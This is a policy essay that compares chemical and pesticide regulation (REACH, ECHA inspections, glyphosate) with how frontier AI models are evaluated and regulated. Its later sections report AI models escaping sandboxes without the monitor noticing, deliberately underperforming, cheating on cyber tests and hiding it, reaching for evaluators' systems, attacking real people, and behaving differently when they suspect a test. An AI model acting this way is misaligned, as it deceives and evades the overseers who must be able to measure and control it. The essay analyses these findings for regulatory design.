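A hazard cut-off lets companies know early which substances will be banned, and officials don't have to predict how farmers will spray them. But the case against relying on hazard alone is strong. A ban may remove a substance that would harm hardly anyone at realistic doses, while a slightly less hazardous one stays on sale and reaches millions of people. Officials also don't have to compare the banned substance with what farmers will use instead. And the categories for carcinogens mainly reflect how strong the evidence is, not how many cancers a substance is likely to cause. The World Health Organization's cancer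 agency grades evidence in a similar way and puts processed meat in the same group as tobacco, although smoking kills far more people.

A hazard-only rule makes most sense when exposure is very hard to control or measure, the harm is irreversible, and good alternatives exist. Otherwise, regulators should respond to a hazard by examining exposure and alternatives more closely.

Toxicologists use safety factors when they know something about the dose but too little about how people will react. They find the highest dose that causes no observed harm in animals and traditionally divide it by 100. One factor of ten allows for people being more sensitive than the animals, and another allows for differences between people. If that dose in rats is 5 milligrams per kilogram of body weight a day, the limit for people is 0.05 milligrams per kilogram, or 1 milligram a day for a child weighing 20 kilograms.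 Regulators may add a further factor if important studies are missing. US pesticide law requires an extra factor of ten to protect children unless reliable data show that a smaller one is safe.

The safety factor of 100 began as a convention, and nobody can calculate from it how likely harm is at the limit. The method also assumes that a substance is harmless below some dose, which may not be true of carcinogens that damage DNA. Larger margins are not always safer. Sunstein warns that combining several can push people towards more dangerous products.

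### Risk numbers and capability cut-offs for AI

An AI regulator could set a numerical risk threshold, as aviation regulators do. Aircraft designers generally have to show that a failure that would destroy the plane is expected less than once in a billion flight hours. To do this, they can draw on component tests and records of millions of flights. A similar rule for AI might prohibit the release of any model with more than a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of helping to cause a biological attack with mass casualties.

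It would be very hard to show whether a model met that threshold. Suppose experts estimate that between 0.1 and 1 capable groups a year will attempt an attack with the model's help. They put the chance that the model provides decisive help at 0.1–1%, and the chance that the police then fail to stop the attack at 1–10%. Multiplying the lowest figures gives a risk of one in a million, and multiplying the highest gives one in a thousand. The threshold lies between them, so a developer could pass or fail depending on which defensible figures it chose.

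A capability cut-off removes the need for most of these estimates. The regulator asks whether the model can do something specific, such as guide a person with basic training through the steps of making a dangerous virus, and requires stronger safeguards if it can. Several leading developers' safety policies use such cut-offs. Their weakness, as with the hazard cut-offs for pesticides, is that they don't account for how many people will use the ability, what safeguards surround it or what good the model does. This matters a lot for a model that only vetted hospitals can use, but less for one whose weights anyone can download, since the developer no longer controls exposure.

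Capability cut-offs are the better basis for most decisions about frontier models, provided that crossing one leads to safeguards rather than an automatic ban. The regulator could allow restricted access, just as EU pesticide law allows negligible exposure. Rough risk estimates would still help it decide where to set the cut-offs and how strong to make the safeguards. It should compare each new model with a fixed level of acceptable risk as well as with its predecessor, because small increases in risk could otherwise add up to a large one.

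A safety factor for AI would mean setting the cut-off somewhat below the level of ability that experts consider dangerous, in case a test has underestimated the model. Some margin is sensible, but AI researchers have no equivalent of the curve that toxicologists can measure between dose and effect. Nobody knows whether halving a score on a biology test halves the danger, so a factor of ten would give a false impression of precision.

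The worked example also suggests that the authority should be allowed to delay a release only if it names the test it is waiting for, says which results would lead to release or restriction, and explains why it expects an answer in time. A six-month pause "to understand the risks" would not qualify if no planned research could change the decision. A six-week delay would probably qualify if evaluators needed that time to finish comparing amateurs with the model to amateurs without it. The value of delay would also depend on what society was losing in the meantime, which later evidence on the losses caused by precaution can help to estimate.

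Kaivanto (2025), in *The Precautionary Principle and the Innovation Principle*, doubts that this kind of learning works for general-purpose models. Kaivanto argues that a regulator should block a product, allow it, or wait and monitor it, depending on the expected losses from false positives and false negatives. A limited, officially supervised trial, or regulatory sandbox, can help the regulator estimate those losses, but a foundation model has too many possible uses for anyone to establish the losses credibly. This is a good reason not to expect a short trial to show that a model is safe overall. Regulators can still use a trial to test something narrower, such as whether the model helps amateurs with one kind of attack, and that may be enough to decide on a particular safeguard.

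Delay can be worthwhile even if nobody learns anything from it, provided it gives people time to prepare. Software companies might use a few weeks to repair flaws that a new model could help criminals exploit. If waiting reduced the harm in the worked example from 1,000 to 500, at the same cost of 10, it would be better than immediate release when the probability of harm was above about 2%, the same threshold as for a test that misses half of harmful products. The authority would have to specify the preparations and their deadline, because a delay in which nobody repairs anything would only postpone the danger.

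## Who supplies the safety data

Waiting for better evidence makes sense only if somebody is producing it. REACH makes companies mainly responsible for this, under a rule headed "No data, no market". But ECHA checks only that the data are present before it lets a substance onto the market, and it examines their quality later, if at all. By the end of 2025 it had inspected fewer than a quarter of all dossiers, and many of those had gaps.

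### One substance from filing to sale

Suppose a Belgian manufacturer plans to make 150 tonnes a year of V, the waterproofing compound from the earlier example, and a Spanish importer plans to bring in 20 tonnes. Both must first ask ECHA whether anyone has already registered V. Companies with the same substance get in touch through these inquiries, so that nobody repeats an animal test that somebody else has already paid for. ECHA received 5,131 inquiries in 2025, according to its *Annual Report 2025* (2026).

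The two companies then file a joint dossier. One submits the hazard data for both, and each reports its own identity and tonnage. They share the cost of the studies. Each higher tonnage band adds data requirements to those of the bands below it.

| Tonnes per year | Examples of what the company must add |
|---|---|
| 1 to 10 | Skin and eye irritation, a mutation test in bacteria, toxicity to water fleas and algae |
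| 10 to 100 | A 28-day study in rats, a screening test for effects on reproduction, toxicity to fish, a chemical safety report |
| 100 to 1,000 | A 90-day study in rats, a study of effects on unborn young, longer tests on aquatic life |
| 1,000 or more | A fuller study of reproduction, a study of unborn young in a second species, sometimes a cancer study |

The manufacturer has to cover the first three bands and the importer only the first two.

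A dossier can be complete without some of these tests. Companies need ECHA's permission before they start the larger animal studies, so the manufacturer can file a proposal for the 90-day study and begin selling V before the study starts. It can also argue that a test is unnecessary because a similar substance has already undergone it. This argument, known as read-across, spares animals and can be sound. About 75% of registrations use it, according to ECHA figures cited in *Chemical Evaluation* (Loonen, Romano and colleagues, 2019), a report for the European Environmental Bureau (EEB), a network of campaign groups. ECHA attributes much of the non-compliance it finds to poor justifications for skipping tests.

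The largest gap in the evidence about V was how much of it passes through human skin. REACH's standard list doesn't require a new test to measure this. The companies only have to assess absorption from the available information, so V could go on sale with the amount still unknown.

ECHA has three weeks to check that the dossier is complete. Software looks for missing items, and in 2025 staff also checked 31% of dossiers by hand. The law expressly excludes the quality of the data from this check. If something is missing, ECHA asks for it and sets a deadline. Otherwise each company gets a registration number and may sell V.

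In 2025 ECHA received 13,978 new and updated dossiers and asked for corrections 639 times. It issued 13,600 positive decisions, and 151 negative ones to companies that had not supplied complete data or had not paid the fee. A pass rate of almost 99% is unsurprising when companies know in advance what the check covers, but it means a registration number is poor evidence that anyone outside the company has judged a substance safe.

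Until 2016, ECHA used only software to check that dossiers were complete, and the software missed gaps. Loonen and colleagues think substances with incomplete dossiers are probably still on sale, because companies don't face the stricter check introduced since then unless they update their dossiers.

### What inspection found

ECHA may later check any dossier to see whether its data meet the legal requirements. If they don't, it drafts a decision ordering the company to fill the gaps, takes comments from the company and the member states, and sets a deadline. The substance normally stays on sale in the meantime. JD Supra, a legal news site, reported that ECHA originally had to check at least 5% of dossiers and that the target later rose to 20%.

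By the end of 2025, ECHA had checked 16,100 registrations, or 23.5% of all dossiers, according to CIRS Group's *ECHA Releases 2025 Annual Statistics on Chemical Evaluations*, a summary by a consultancy that helps companies register chemicals. In 2025 it made 214 checks, of which 190 covered the full range of requirements and 24 were narrower. One check can cover many registrations of the same substance. ECHA also asked companies for more data in 208 final decisions that year.

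Dividing 208 by 214 gives 97%, which is not a reliable failure rate for dossiers. A final decision comes some time after the check, so many of the 208 presumably belong to checks from earlier years. More importantly, ECHA picks dossiers that look likely to have gaps. This is a sensible use of a small staff, but it means the results cannot be used to judge the quality of the other dossiers.

The same problem affects older figures. In its first ten years of inspections, ECHA made 1,952 checks and found 70% of the dossiers non-compliant. The non-compliance rate was 61% in 2013, 91% in 2016 and 68% in 2017, according to Loonen and colleagues. The quality of the whole database can hardly have changed that fast, so the swings probably reflect which dossiers ECHA chose to check.

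A German review gives a better idea of overall quality because it was not limited to suspect dossiers. The Federal Institute for Risk Assessment and the Umweltbundesamt examined the dossiers for the substances sold in the largest amounts. They judged each required item, such as the data on cancer or bioaccumulation, separately.

| Tonnes per year | Items that met the requirements | Items that did not | Items too complex to judge without more work |
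|---|---|---|---|
| More than 1,000 | 31% | 32% | 37% |
| 100 to 1,000 | 44% | 19% | 37% |

The review is several years old, and it left many items undecided. For the largest-volume chemicals, the true share of faulty items could therefore be anywhere between a third and two thirds. Even a third is bad, since REACH requires the most data for these substances.

Officials have broadly accepted that there is a problem. A European Commission background paper (2021) put the share of fully compliant registration dossiers at only about a third, although inspectors checking companies' compliance with chemicals law more generally had found an average compliance rate of 82% over ten years. The figure for dossiers sounds worse than the German one partly because a single faulty item makes a whole dossier non-compliant. Nobody can tell from a faulty dossier whether the substance is dangerous.

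Inspection seems to work where it happens. Loonen and colleagues report that about 85% of the items ECHA had found non-compliant were in order after companies responded to its decisions. In most of the remaining cases, ECHA referred the company to the national authorities, which are responsible for penalties, and 76 of these referrals were unresolved at the end of 2017.

ECHA must report on REACH every five years, and its latest report, published in June 2026, covers 2021 to 2025. According to CIRS Group's summary, ECHA evaluated more than 10,000 dossiers in those years and issued 1,198 decisions demanding 6,693 further items of information, or between five and six per decision. ECHA had checked 34.5% of the registrations above 100 tonnes a year.

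ECHA made 313 checks in 2024, according to *ECHA Updates Annual Evaluation Statistics and Recommendations to Registrants on Improving Dossiers*, a note from the American law firm Bergeson & Campbell. ECHA made about a third fewer in 2025, and says it missed some of its evaluation targets that year because of changes in its teams' capacity and computer problems in the first half of the year.

### Two readings of the record

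Campaigners conclude that poor dossiers put the burden of proof back on the authorities. If the dossier for V lacks the studies that an authority needs to justify a restriction, the authority must notice the gap, order the studies and wait for them before it can make its case. Loonen and colleagues looked at substances that national authorities were examining in depth because they suspected a danger. For 126 of 196 such substances, the authorities could not reach a conclusion without more information from industry. The proportion is weak evidence about chemicals in general, because these substances were already under suspicion, but good data matter most for such substances.

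The environmental law group ClientEarth makes a similar complaint in *Demand #2 for REACH reform No data, no market* (2023). The authorities had expected to adopt about 11 restrictions a year under REACH, but adopted only about 2.5 a year between January 2011 and March 2022. ClientEarth attributes much of the shortfall to missing data, which is plausible, but data are not the only bottleneck. ClientEarth also notes that six countries prepare nearly 90% of the restrictions that member states propose, and better data would not give the other countries more staff to prepare them.

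Dossiers also go out of date. ClientEarth reports that companies update only about 10% of registrations each year. According to the Food Packaging Forum, a research foundation, ECHA has cited a 2019 finding that 55% of companies had no system for keeping their dossiers current. A company that learns something worrying about V is legally required to add it to the dossier, but there is little to remind it to do so.

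ECHA reads the record more favourably. In its announcement of the June 2026 report, reproduced by Certifico (2026), it says the law is progressing towards its objectives and describes a shift towards systematically examining substances already in the database. *Five years on* (2026), published by the Transition Pathways Platform, an EU website for industry, lists better registration dossiers among the improvements. But ECHA also names data quality and late updates as obstacles. CIRS Group goes further, listing substantial non-compliance in many dossiers and a severe lack of toxicity data on nanoforms, versions of a substance made of extremely small particles.

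The two sides agree on most of the facts and differ mainly over what to compare REACH with. It has fallen well short of its own slogan, but it looks much better than a system with no duty to file. By 2018 companies had registered nearly 22,000 substances, whereas in the United States in the 1990s most high-priority chemicals lacked basic screening data.

A more recent example is Great Britain, which set up its own version of REACH after leaving the EU and let companies carry over their old registrations and supply the data later. HSE, the British regulator, reports in *Information on evaluation activity in 2025 (Article 54 reporting)* that most dossiers still contained little data at the end of 2025. It completed 13 compliance checks that year, and six led to requests for data. Regulators that do not require data at registration may wait a long time for it.

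The claim that dossier quality is improving is harder to assess. ECHA's checks cannot settle it, because ECHA does not choose dossiers at random. Somebody would have to repeat the German review on current dossiers, or check a random sample and publish the result.

The EU had planned to revise REACH partly to make dossiers more compliant, but the Commission indicated in April 2026 that it would not pursue the revision during its current term, according to the Council of the European Union's *REACH Regulation* (2026), a briefing for environment ministers. The Commission intends to adjust technical requirements and strengthen enforcement instead. The briefing also reports that inspectors in 29 countries carried out 2,603 controls and found that one in three substances in imported mixtures lacked the required registration, a more basic failure than poor data.

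### Why the maker should supply the data

The main argument for placing the duty on companies is that they know the most about their products. The maker of V knows its exact composition, its impurities, who buys it and how the coating process works. It can test V more cheaply than a public laboratory, which would first have to find out that V exists. It also profits from the sales, so it seems fair for it to pay for the tests. And if missing data count against the company, it can no longer benefit from secrecy the way the complaining governments did in the dispute over hormones in beef.

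Druzin, Boute and Ramsden apply this reasoning to AI. Developers know most about their systems, so on this view they should have to show that the systems are safe, instead of governments having to show that they are dangerous. A developer knows what data it trained a model on, how the model did in unpublished tests and what users have tried to do with it. Outsiders can query a released model, but they usually cannot see any of this information, and they know even less about unreleased models.

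The argument is strong for a duty to supply data but less conclusive for a duty to persuade the authority. If the authority can demand everything the company knows, it may be able to judge the evidence itself, and the company's better knowledge is no reason to decide every doubtful case against the company. The balance still favours a duty to persuade, because the authority may not know what to ask for, and a company can answer a demand with material that is complete but uninformative. Under REACH, for example, once a substance is registered, doubt about its safety works in the companies' favour, so they gain little from a study that might remove that doubt.

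Some scholars describe REACH as co-management, meaning that industry and the authorities run the system together because neither could do so alone. In their view, regulators depend on industry's knowledge both when they register a substance and when they decide which uses matter and whether a substitute would work. This dependence helps to explain why ECHA has relied so much on letters, guidance and informal contact with companies, since a regulator may hesitate to punish a company whose cooperation it will soon need.

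ClientEarth considers this dependence a structural weakness of any system for collecting information. It wants companies to be required to answer any question from the authorities, and ECHA to commission its own market studies, paid for by fees on the most dangerous substances. Neither measure would end the dependence, but an authority with some information of its own can more easily notice when a company's account is inconsistent.

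The information argument also depends on the company knowing the dangers of its product or being able to find them out, which is a bigger problem for AI than for chemicals. A developer may not know what its model can do until users discover it. For some dangers, the government may know more than the developer, because its weapons experts understand what a terrorist group would lack and may not be free to explain it. In those cases the government has to help design the test, even if the developer pays for it.

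### Filing rules for frontier models

Suppose a developer states in the biological weapons section of its safety report that it compared eight amateurs who used the model with eight who did not, and found no significant difference. The report would pass a completeness check because the section contains a result. An inspector who read the file might find that the participants had two hours, that half of them had never used a chatbot, and that the version tested refused most of the questions. With so few people, even a large effect would probably not have been statistically significant.

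Most AI rules now in force are closer to the completeness check. In California and the EU, for example, no official has to judge the quality of the tests before a model is released. The FRONTIER Act's licensed verifiers would also look at substance, so the bill would go further than REACH does at registration.

A completeness check is still worth having if the law lists what a filing must contain. Under REACH, regulators can reject a dossier that lacks a mutation test because the law requires one. If each developer decides which dangers to test for, regulators cannot call a filing incomplete because it omits a test. An AI law would therefore need at least a short list of compulsory evaluations, which the authority could revise as models change.

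An inspector needs more than a report to check whether it is true. REACH dossiers consist largely of summaries that companies write themselves. ECHA can request an audit of the study behind a summary, to see whether the laboratory followed the international rules on conducting and recording safety tests. It requested 12 such audits in 2025, 11 of them at random. An AI inspector could check results much more thoroughly at little cost, because an evaluation leaves a complete digital record. The developer could hand over the questions, the model's full answers and the scoring code, and the inspector could recompute the score or run the test again on the same model. It is harder to establish whether the test could have detected the danger.

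An authority should inspect a far higher share of filings than ECHA does under REACH, because there are so few frontier developers. If it received 40 filings a year with ten evaluations in each, it could read every filing and still repeat 40 of the 400 evaluations. It should choose some of those 40 at random and the rest where it suspects a problem. The random ones would give an unbiased estimate of the failure rate, which ECHA's method cannot, and would prevent developers from learning which parts of a filing the authority never checks.

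The penalty has to be large enough to make careful work worthwhile. Suppose a proper toxicity study costs €100,000, a company can get a registration number without it, and the chance of an inspector noticing is 20%. If the only consequence is an order to do the study after all, skipping it costs the company €20,000 on average and saves €100,000. Skipping the study is therefore profitable unless the company also risks a fine of at least €400,000. In general, if *C* is the cost of the study and *p* the chance of detection, the fine must be at least *C*(1 − *p*)/*p*, which falls to zero when detection is certain.

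Skimping on safety tests mainly saves an AI developer time, and a later order to repeat a test does not take back the sales the developer has already made. If skipping a thorough evaluation lets a company launch two weeks earlier and earn an extra $50 million, and the chance of detection is again 20%, the fine has to reach $250 million to cancel the expected gain. Even if detection were certain, it would have to be $50 million. California's maximum fine of $1 million per violation is much too small to deter this by itself, although bad publicity and lawsuits may add to its effect. The EU's maximum of 3% of worldwide turnover would be $300 million for a company with sales of $10 billion, which would be enough in this example if the Commission were willing to impose it.

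An authority could also take the model off the market until the developer corrects the filing. This would remove the reward for launching early with poor evidence and give developers a strong reason to get the filing right the first time. But it would disrupt customers who had done nothing wrong, so it seems better suited to serious or deliberate faults than to a missing appendix. For lesser faults, the authority could publish the developer's name and what was wrong with the filing. Campaigners have asked ECHA for this kind of openness for years, and it costs almost nothing.

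## Whether the tests can bear the burden of proof

Fines for poor evidence deter companies only if people agree on what good evidence is. Toxicologists have had standard tests since the 1980s, and a company that runs them properly knows that regulators in dozens of countries will accept the data. Nobody has built comparable tests for frontier models. Evaluators can often show that a model has a dangerous ability, but they cannot yet reliably show that it lacks one, and the newest models often infer that they may be in a test.

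### How toxicologists built their tests

In 1976 American officials discovered that Industrial Bio-Test, an Illinois laboratory that tested chemicals and drugs for their manufacturers, had fabricated data. The laboratory had run a large share of the country's toxicology tests, and the manufacturers had to repeat many of them. The US Food and Drug Administration responded in 1978 with rules on good laboratory practice. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, adopted similar rules in 1981.

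Under these rules, one named scientist is responsible for each study and approves a written plan before it starts. The laboratory keeps the raw data and tissue samples. Staff who did not work on the study check it, and government inspectors visit regularly and compare finished reports with the raw data. This makes fraud harder and lets other scientists reconstruct what happened. But a laboratory can follow every rule and still run a test that is unlikely to find harm.

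The OECD's test guidelines cover the design of studies. For the 90-day rat study that REACH requires above 100 tonnes, the guideline calls for at least three dose groups and an untreated control group, each with at least ten males and ten females. It also lists the organs to weigh and the tissues to examine. The highest dose should normally be large enough to cause some toxic effect, and it is usually far above what people encounter, so if the rats stay healthy even at a very high dose, the study provides real evidence of safety.

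An OECD decision of 1981 requires member countries to accept each other's data if the laboratory followed the guidelines and good laboratory practice. India, Brazil and several other non-members have joined. The maker of V can therefore test it once and file the same study in Europe, Japan and the United States. In 2019 the OECD estimated the savings at more than €309 million a year. Each government still draws its own conclusions from the data.

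A new test guideline can take nearly a decade. Its developers must show that a laboratory gets the same result when it repeats the test, that other laboratories get it too, and that the test correctly sorts substances whose effects scientists already know. Outside experts then review the work, and member countries must agree to adopt it. In 1998 the OECD began work on a fairly simple test for oestrogen-like chemicals, in which researchers dose female rats for a few days and weigh the uterus, which grows if the substance acts like oestrogen. The OECD adopted the test in 2007.

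Standard tests still miss a good deal because they usually examine one substance at a time, while people encounter many at once. In 2002 researchers in London combined eight weak oestrogen-like chemicals, each at a concentration too low to have a detectable effect alone. The mixture had a clear effect on yeast cells engineered to respond to oestrogen. Nobody could test every combination, since 100 substances already form 4,950 pairs. Regulators could add another safety factor for mixtures, but its size would be partly arbitrary.

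Damage to the hormone system is also easy to miss because it can begin before birth and appear decades later. Doctors once prescribed DES, a synthetic oestrogen, to pregnant women, and some of their daughters developed a rare vaginal cancer in their teens and twenties. A 90-day study in young adult rats could not detect such an effect. Test guidelines cover only the effects their writers anticipated. In 2023 the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) cut its safe daily intake of bisphenol A by a factor of 20,000, mainly because academic researchers had seen changes in the immune cells of mice that standard tests do not measure. Germany's Federal Institute for Risk Assessment considered the new limit much too strict.

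### Glyphosate and the studies nobody sees

Companies pay for most safety studies and choose the laboratory. In 2005 the biologists Frederick vom Saal and Claude Hughes counted published animal studies of bisphenol A at low doses. They found that 94 of the 104 government-funded studies reported significant effects, while none of the 11 industry-funded studies did. The gap is too wide to ignore, though it does not prove that companies distorted their results, since vom Saal was a prominent critic of the chemical and academic journals tend to prefer positive findings.

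Much of the dispute over glyphosate, the world's most widely used weedkiller, concerned company studies that outsiders could not read. In March 2015 the World Health Organization's cancer agency classified glyphosate as probably carcinogenic. That November the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) concluded that it was unlikely to cause cancer in people. The cancer agency had considered only public evidence, including studies of commercial weedkillers that contain other ingredients. EFSA focused on glyphosate itself and also used unpublished studies from manufacturers.

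But the two bodies also interpreted a few of the same mouse studies differently. In these studies, rare tumours became more common as the dose rose. The cancer agency gave weight to this trend, while EFSA stressed that no single dose group had significantly more tumours than the untreated mice. Both are recognised ways to analyse such data, so the two bodies could disagree about the results even though the animals had been treated according to standard tests.

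In March 2019 EU judges ruled that EFSA had been wrong to withhold parts of the glyphosate studies as confidential. By then, emails from American lawsuits had suggested that staff at Monsanto, the manufacturer, helped write an influential review published in 2000 under the names of outside scientists. The journal retracted the review in 2025. EU regulators have not changed their view of glyphosate, and in 2023 the Commission renewed its approval for ten years. They may well be right, but for years they asked the public to trust their conclusion when it could not check the evidence.

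More than a million Europeans signed a petition to ban glyphosate and end approvals based on unpublished industry studies. The EU responded with Regulation 2019/1381, which has applied since March 2021 to applications for pesticides, GMOs, food additives and other products that EFSA assesses. A company must notify EFSA when it commissions a study to support an application, and EU laboratories must notify the same study separately. If the company later leaves out a notified study, or submits one that it never notified, EFSA treats the application as invalid unless there is a good reason. The company can correct the fault and reapply, but EFSA then waits six months before it starts to check the new application. EFSA also publishes the studies, except for legitimately confidential details.

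Hiding results can have a large effect. Suppose V is harmful and a proper study has an 80% chance of detecting the harm. A company that runs one study has a 20% chance of a clean result. If it runs five independent studies and submits only the best, its chance of having a clean result to submit rises to 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%. With notification, EFSA would know about all five studies.

The rule has gaps. It covers only studies meant to support an application, so a company can run early trials without notifying anyone before it decides to apply. Laboratories outside the EU have to notify only where an international agreement provides for it, which makes a secret study there harder to discover. The company also still chooses the laboratory. But the regulation removes the easiest way to hide a bad result and adds little burden for honest applicants.

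### What an AI evaluation can prove

Because AI evaluators have no agreed guidelines, competent teams can report very different results for what looks like the same test. In December 2024 OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved more than 25% of the problems in FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics questions. When Epoch AI tested the released version in April 2025, the model solved about 10%. Epoch AI suggested that OpenAI might have used better supporting software, allowed more computing time or tested a different selection of problems.

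How evaluators count results also matters. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, asked models to break out of a simulated sandbox, an isolated environment that limits a model's access. A monitoring program watched the models' actions but could not read their reasoning. 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the work, gives the results for Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2. In the weakest sandbox, a version of the model without its usual safeguards escaped unnoticed in 45% of its attempts, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. But it refused to try in 64% of its test runs. If it refused equally often in the weakest sandbox, it escaped unnoticed in only about 16% of all runs there. The 45% figure better indicates what the model could do if somebody trained it not to refuse.

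A developer could exploit this freedom. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh and colleagues, 2025) reports that Meta privately tested 27 variants of its models on a popular public ranking before it released Llama 4. A company could just as easily try several versions of a safety test and report the one that made its model look least dangerous. This would be much quicker than repeating a rat study, because an evaluation may take hours instead of months. AI rules could borrow the notification duty. Before each formal evaluation, the developer would tell the authority which model version it was testing, what it would measure and how many attempts the model would get. It would later have to report every result. The duty would have to exclude the routine tests that developers run constantly during training, or the notices would overwhelm the authority.

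Notification cannot turn a failure to find an ability into proof that the ability is absent. Suppose evaluators ask a model 100 times for working instructions for a weapon and it never supplies them. If the true success rate were 3%, there would still be a 5% chance of seeing no successes, because 0.97¹⁰⁰ is about 0.05. The evaluators can therefore say with 95% confidence only that the rate is below about 3%, so 10,000 such requests from users could still succeed up to 300 times. This calculation also assumes that users would ask in the same way as the evaluators, whereas a determined attacker would try other wordings, add tools or retrain the model.

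Toxicologists handle a similar problem by giving animals very high doses. The closest equivalent for AI is elicitation, which means trying hard to bring out a model's full ability, for example by training it not to refuse, connecting it to tools and allowing many attempts. A clean result after strong elicitation is much more convincing than one from a few simple questions, but nobody knows how much elicitation is enough. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), an exercise by AISI and others, one team trained some models to underperform deliberately, and a second team could not reliably tell them from honest models. *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?* (2026), a summary of AISI research by the law firm CMS, reports that models could underperform when told to, but that AISI had not seen them do so spontaneously by the end of 2025.

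Cheating can inflate a model's test score. In July 2026 AISI tested five frontier models for cheating on cybersecurity tasks. All five cheated, and most did not admit it when asked, according to *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026). AISI calls its count of cheating attempts a lower bound because the detection program may miss some. In one case, evaluators had mistakenly made a task impossible, and the model ran code on an outside service to try to reach AISI's evaluation systems. A high score may therefore overstate what a model can do honestly, though skill at cheating could itself be dangerous.

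Evaluators also have to keep the test from hurting anyone. During another cyber evaluation in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 attacked real people who had nothing to do with the task. According to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), the institute paused its riskiest cyber tests, then tightened internet access, began monitoring tests in real time and reconsidered how it designs them. These precautions seem clearly right. But AISI had originally allowed internet access because real attackers have it, so a safer test may be less realistic.

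### Models that suspect a test

Unlike a rat in a safety test, a frontier model may behave better because it knows it is being assessed. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2 December 2026) reports that several properties that make models possible to monitor are weakening. In one test before release, according to 凤凰网, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of runs that it might be in an alignment evaluation, meaning a test of whether it behaves as its developer intends. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading it.

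The 96% figure measures how often the model considered the possibility of a test, not how often this changed its behaviour. Anthropic's researchers came closer to measuring the latter by using tools that read a model's internal states and having another model score whether awareness of a test had shaped a real choice. It had done so for Mythos 5.2 in 43% of the transcripts from one automated audit, up from 32–36% for three other recent Anthropic models. These figures come from Anthropic's own safety documentation. The blogger cheema (2026) objects in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that the company barely estimates whether this awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. A regulator would need that estimate, because a model's suspicion does little harm to the result if the model would have behaved just as well without it.

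Researchers can try to measure how a model's suspicion that it is being tested affects its behaviour by suppressing the internal signals that represent that suspicion and repeating the test. Anthropic did this with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, and misbehaviour increased in some cases. The method is promising, but it depends on finding the right signals, and suppressing them may also change other behaviour.

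After the attacks by Mythos 5, researchers replayed the scenario with newer Claude models, which attacked less often. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether better training or greater awareness of being tested explains the improvement. The lower attack rate could mean that the models had become safer or that they had become better at spotting tests.

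Bad results are easier to interpret than good ones. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on poor grounds, that its targets were only simulated. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, therefore recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour as important evidence even if the model appears to think it is in a simulation. This seems right, because a model that can convince itself that its victims are imaginary could do the same outside a test. It also means that evaluations of behaviour give stronger support to a regulator who wants to restrict a model than to a developer who wants to prove it is safe.

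Reading a model's written reasoning helps evaluators notice when it suspects it is being tested, but this check may be getting weaker. AISI found that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could solve, without writing down any working, mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes. The earlier models it tested had managed only problems that would take about six minutes. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) write in AISI's technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, that some of the properties they track are weakening faster than they expected. A test guideline that took nine years to validate, as the oestrogen test did, would be useless if models changed this much in the meantime.

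### Safety cases

Without standard tests, a developer could submit a safety case, a written argument, backed by evidence, that its system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The argument starts with a main claim, for example that a model will not substantially help amateurs make a biological weapon. The developer might support this by arguing that the model lacks the necessary knowledge, that safeguards block access to that knowledge, or that monitors would catch misuse. Each of these arguments needs evidence, and a reviewer can challenge any of them.

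Britain required safety cases for offshore oil platforms after the Piper Alpha explosion killed 167 people in 1988. Safety cases suit installations that differ too much for one detailed checklist. For AI, their main advantage is that the developer has to explain why a result matters. A company reporting that a model failed a biology test would also have to argue that the test was hard enough, that elicitation was thorough and that the model was not underperforming on purpose. It could also count safeguards that a capability test does not measure, and it could revise the argument when methods improved.

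But a company may use a safety case to defend a conclusion it has already reached. In 2006 a British Nimrod military aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. An official inquiry found that the aircraft's safety case was full of errors, and that the people who prepared it had assumed the aircraft was safe anyway. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) draws a similar lesson from research on Japan's nuclear industry before the Fukushima disaster, where formal compliance hid safety problems that officials preferred to overlook.

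Anthropic publishes risk reports that resemble safety cases. In May 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, reviewed one in which the company rated the catastrophic risk from automated AI research as very low (METR, 2026). METR would probably have disagreed based on the report's evidence alone, but it accepted the conclusion because of evidence that had appeared since the model's release, including its own evaluations and the lack of public reports that the model had automated any key area of research. The report should have failed under a rule that placed the burden of proof on the developer, even though METR thought its conclusion was correct. A regulator deciding before release would not have had that later evidence.

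METR's later *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from its models in July was low, but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Reviewers can disagree with a company about whether a threshold has been crossed even when they have seen its confidential data. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, argues that it is too early to rely on verifying safety cases at all. She says scientists have no settled methods for measuring the risk of losing control of AI, and companies' claims are too imprecise to prove or disprove. She wants outside investigators to produce much more evidence first and to publish as much of it as they can.

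Cotra's criticism applies most strongly to claims about how a model will behave in general. A safety case about one ability and one set of safeguards is easier to check, and asking for it now would expose where the evidence is missing. But a regulator would be wrong to accept a well-written document in place of evidence that nobody knows how to produce.

### Who runs the tests

In toxicology, the manufacturer can pay the laboratory because guidelines, inspections and archived data limit how far the laboratory can skew the results. AI evaluators have much more discretion, so their independence matters more. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories hired their own pollution auditors. The auditors routinely reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher.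 For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors reported far more honestly, and the factories then polluted less. The researchers made these changes together, so the experiment does not show how much of the improvement came from changing who paid.

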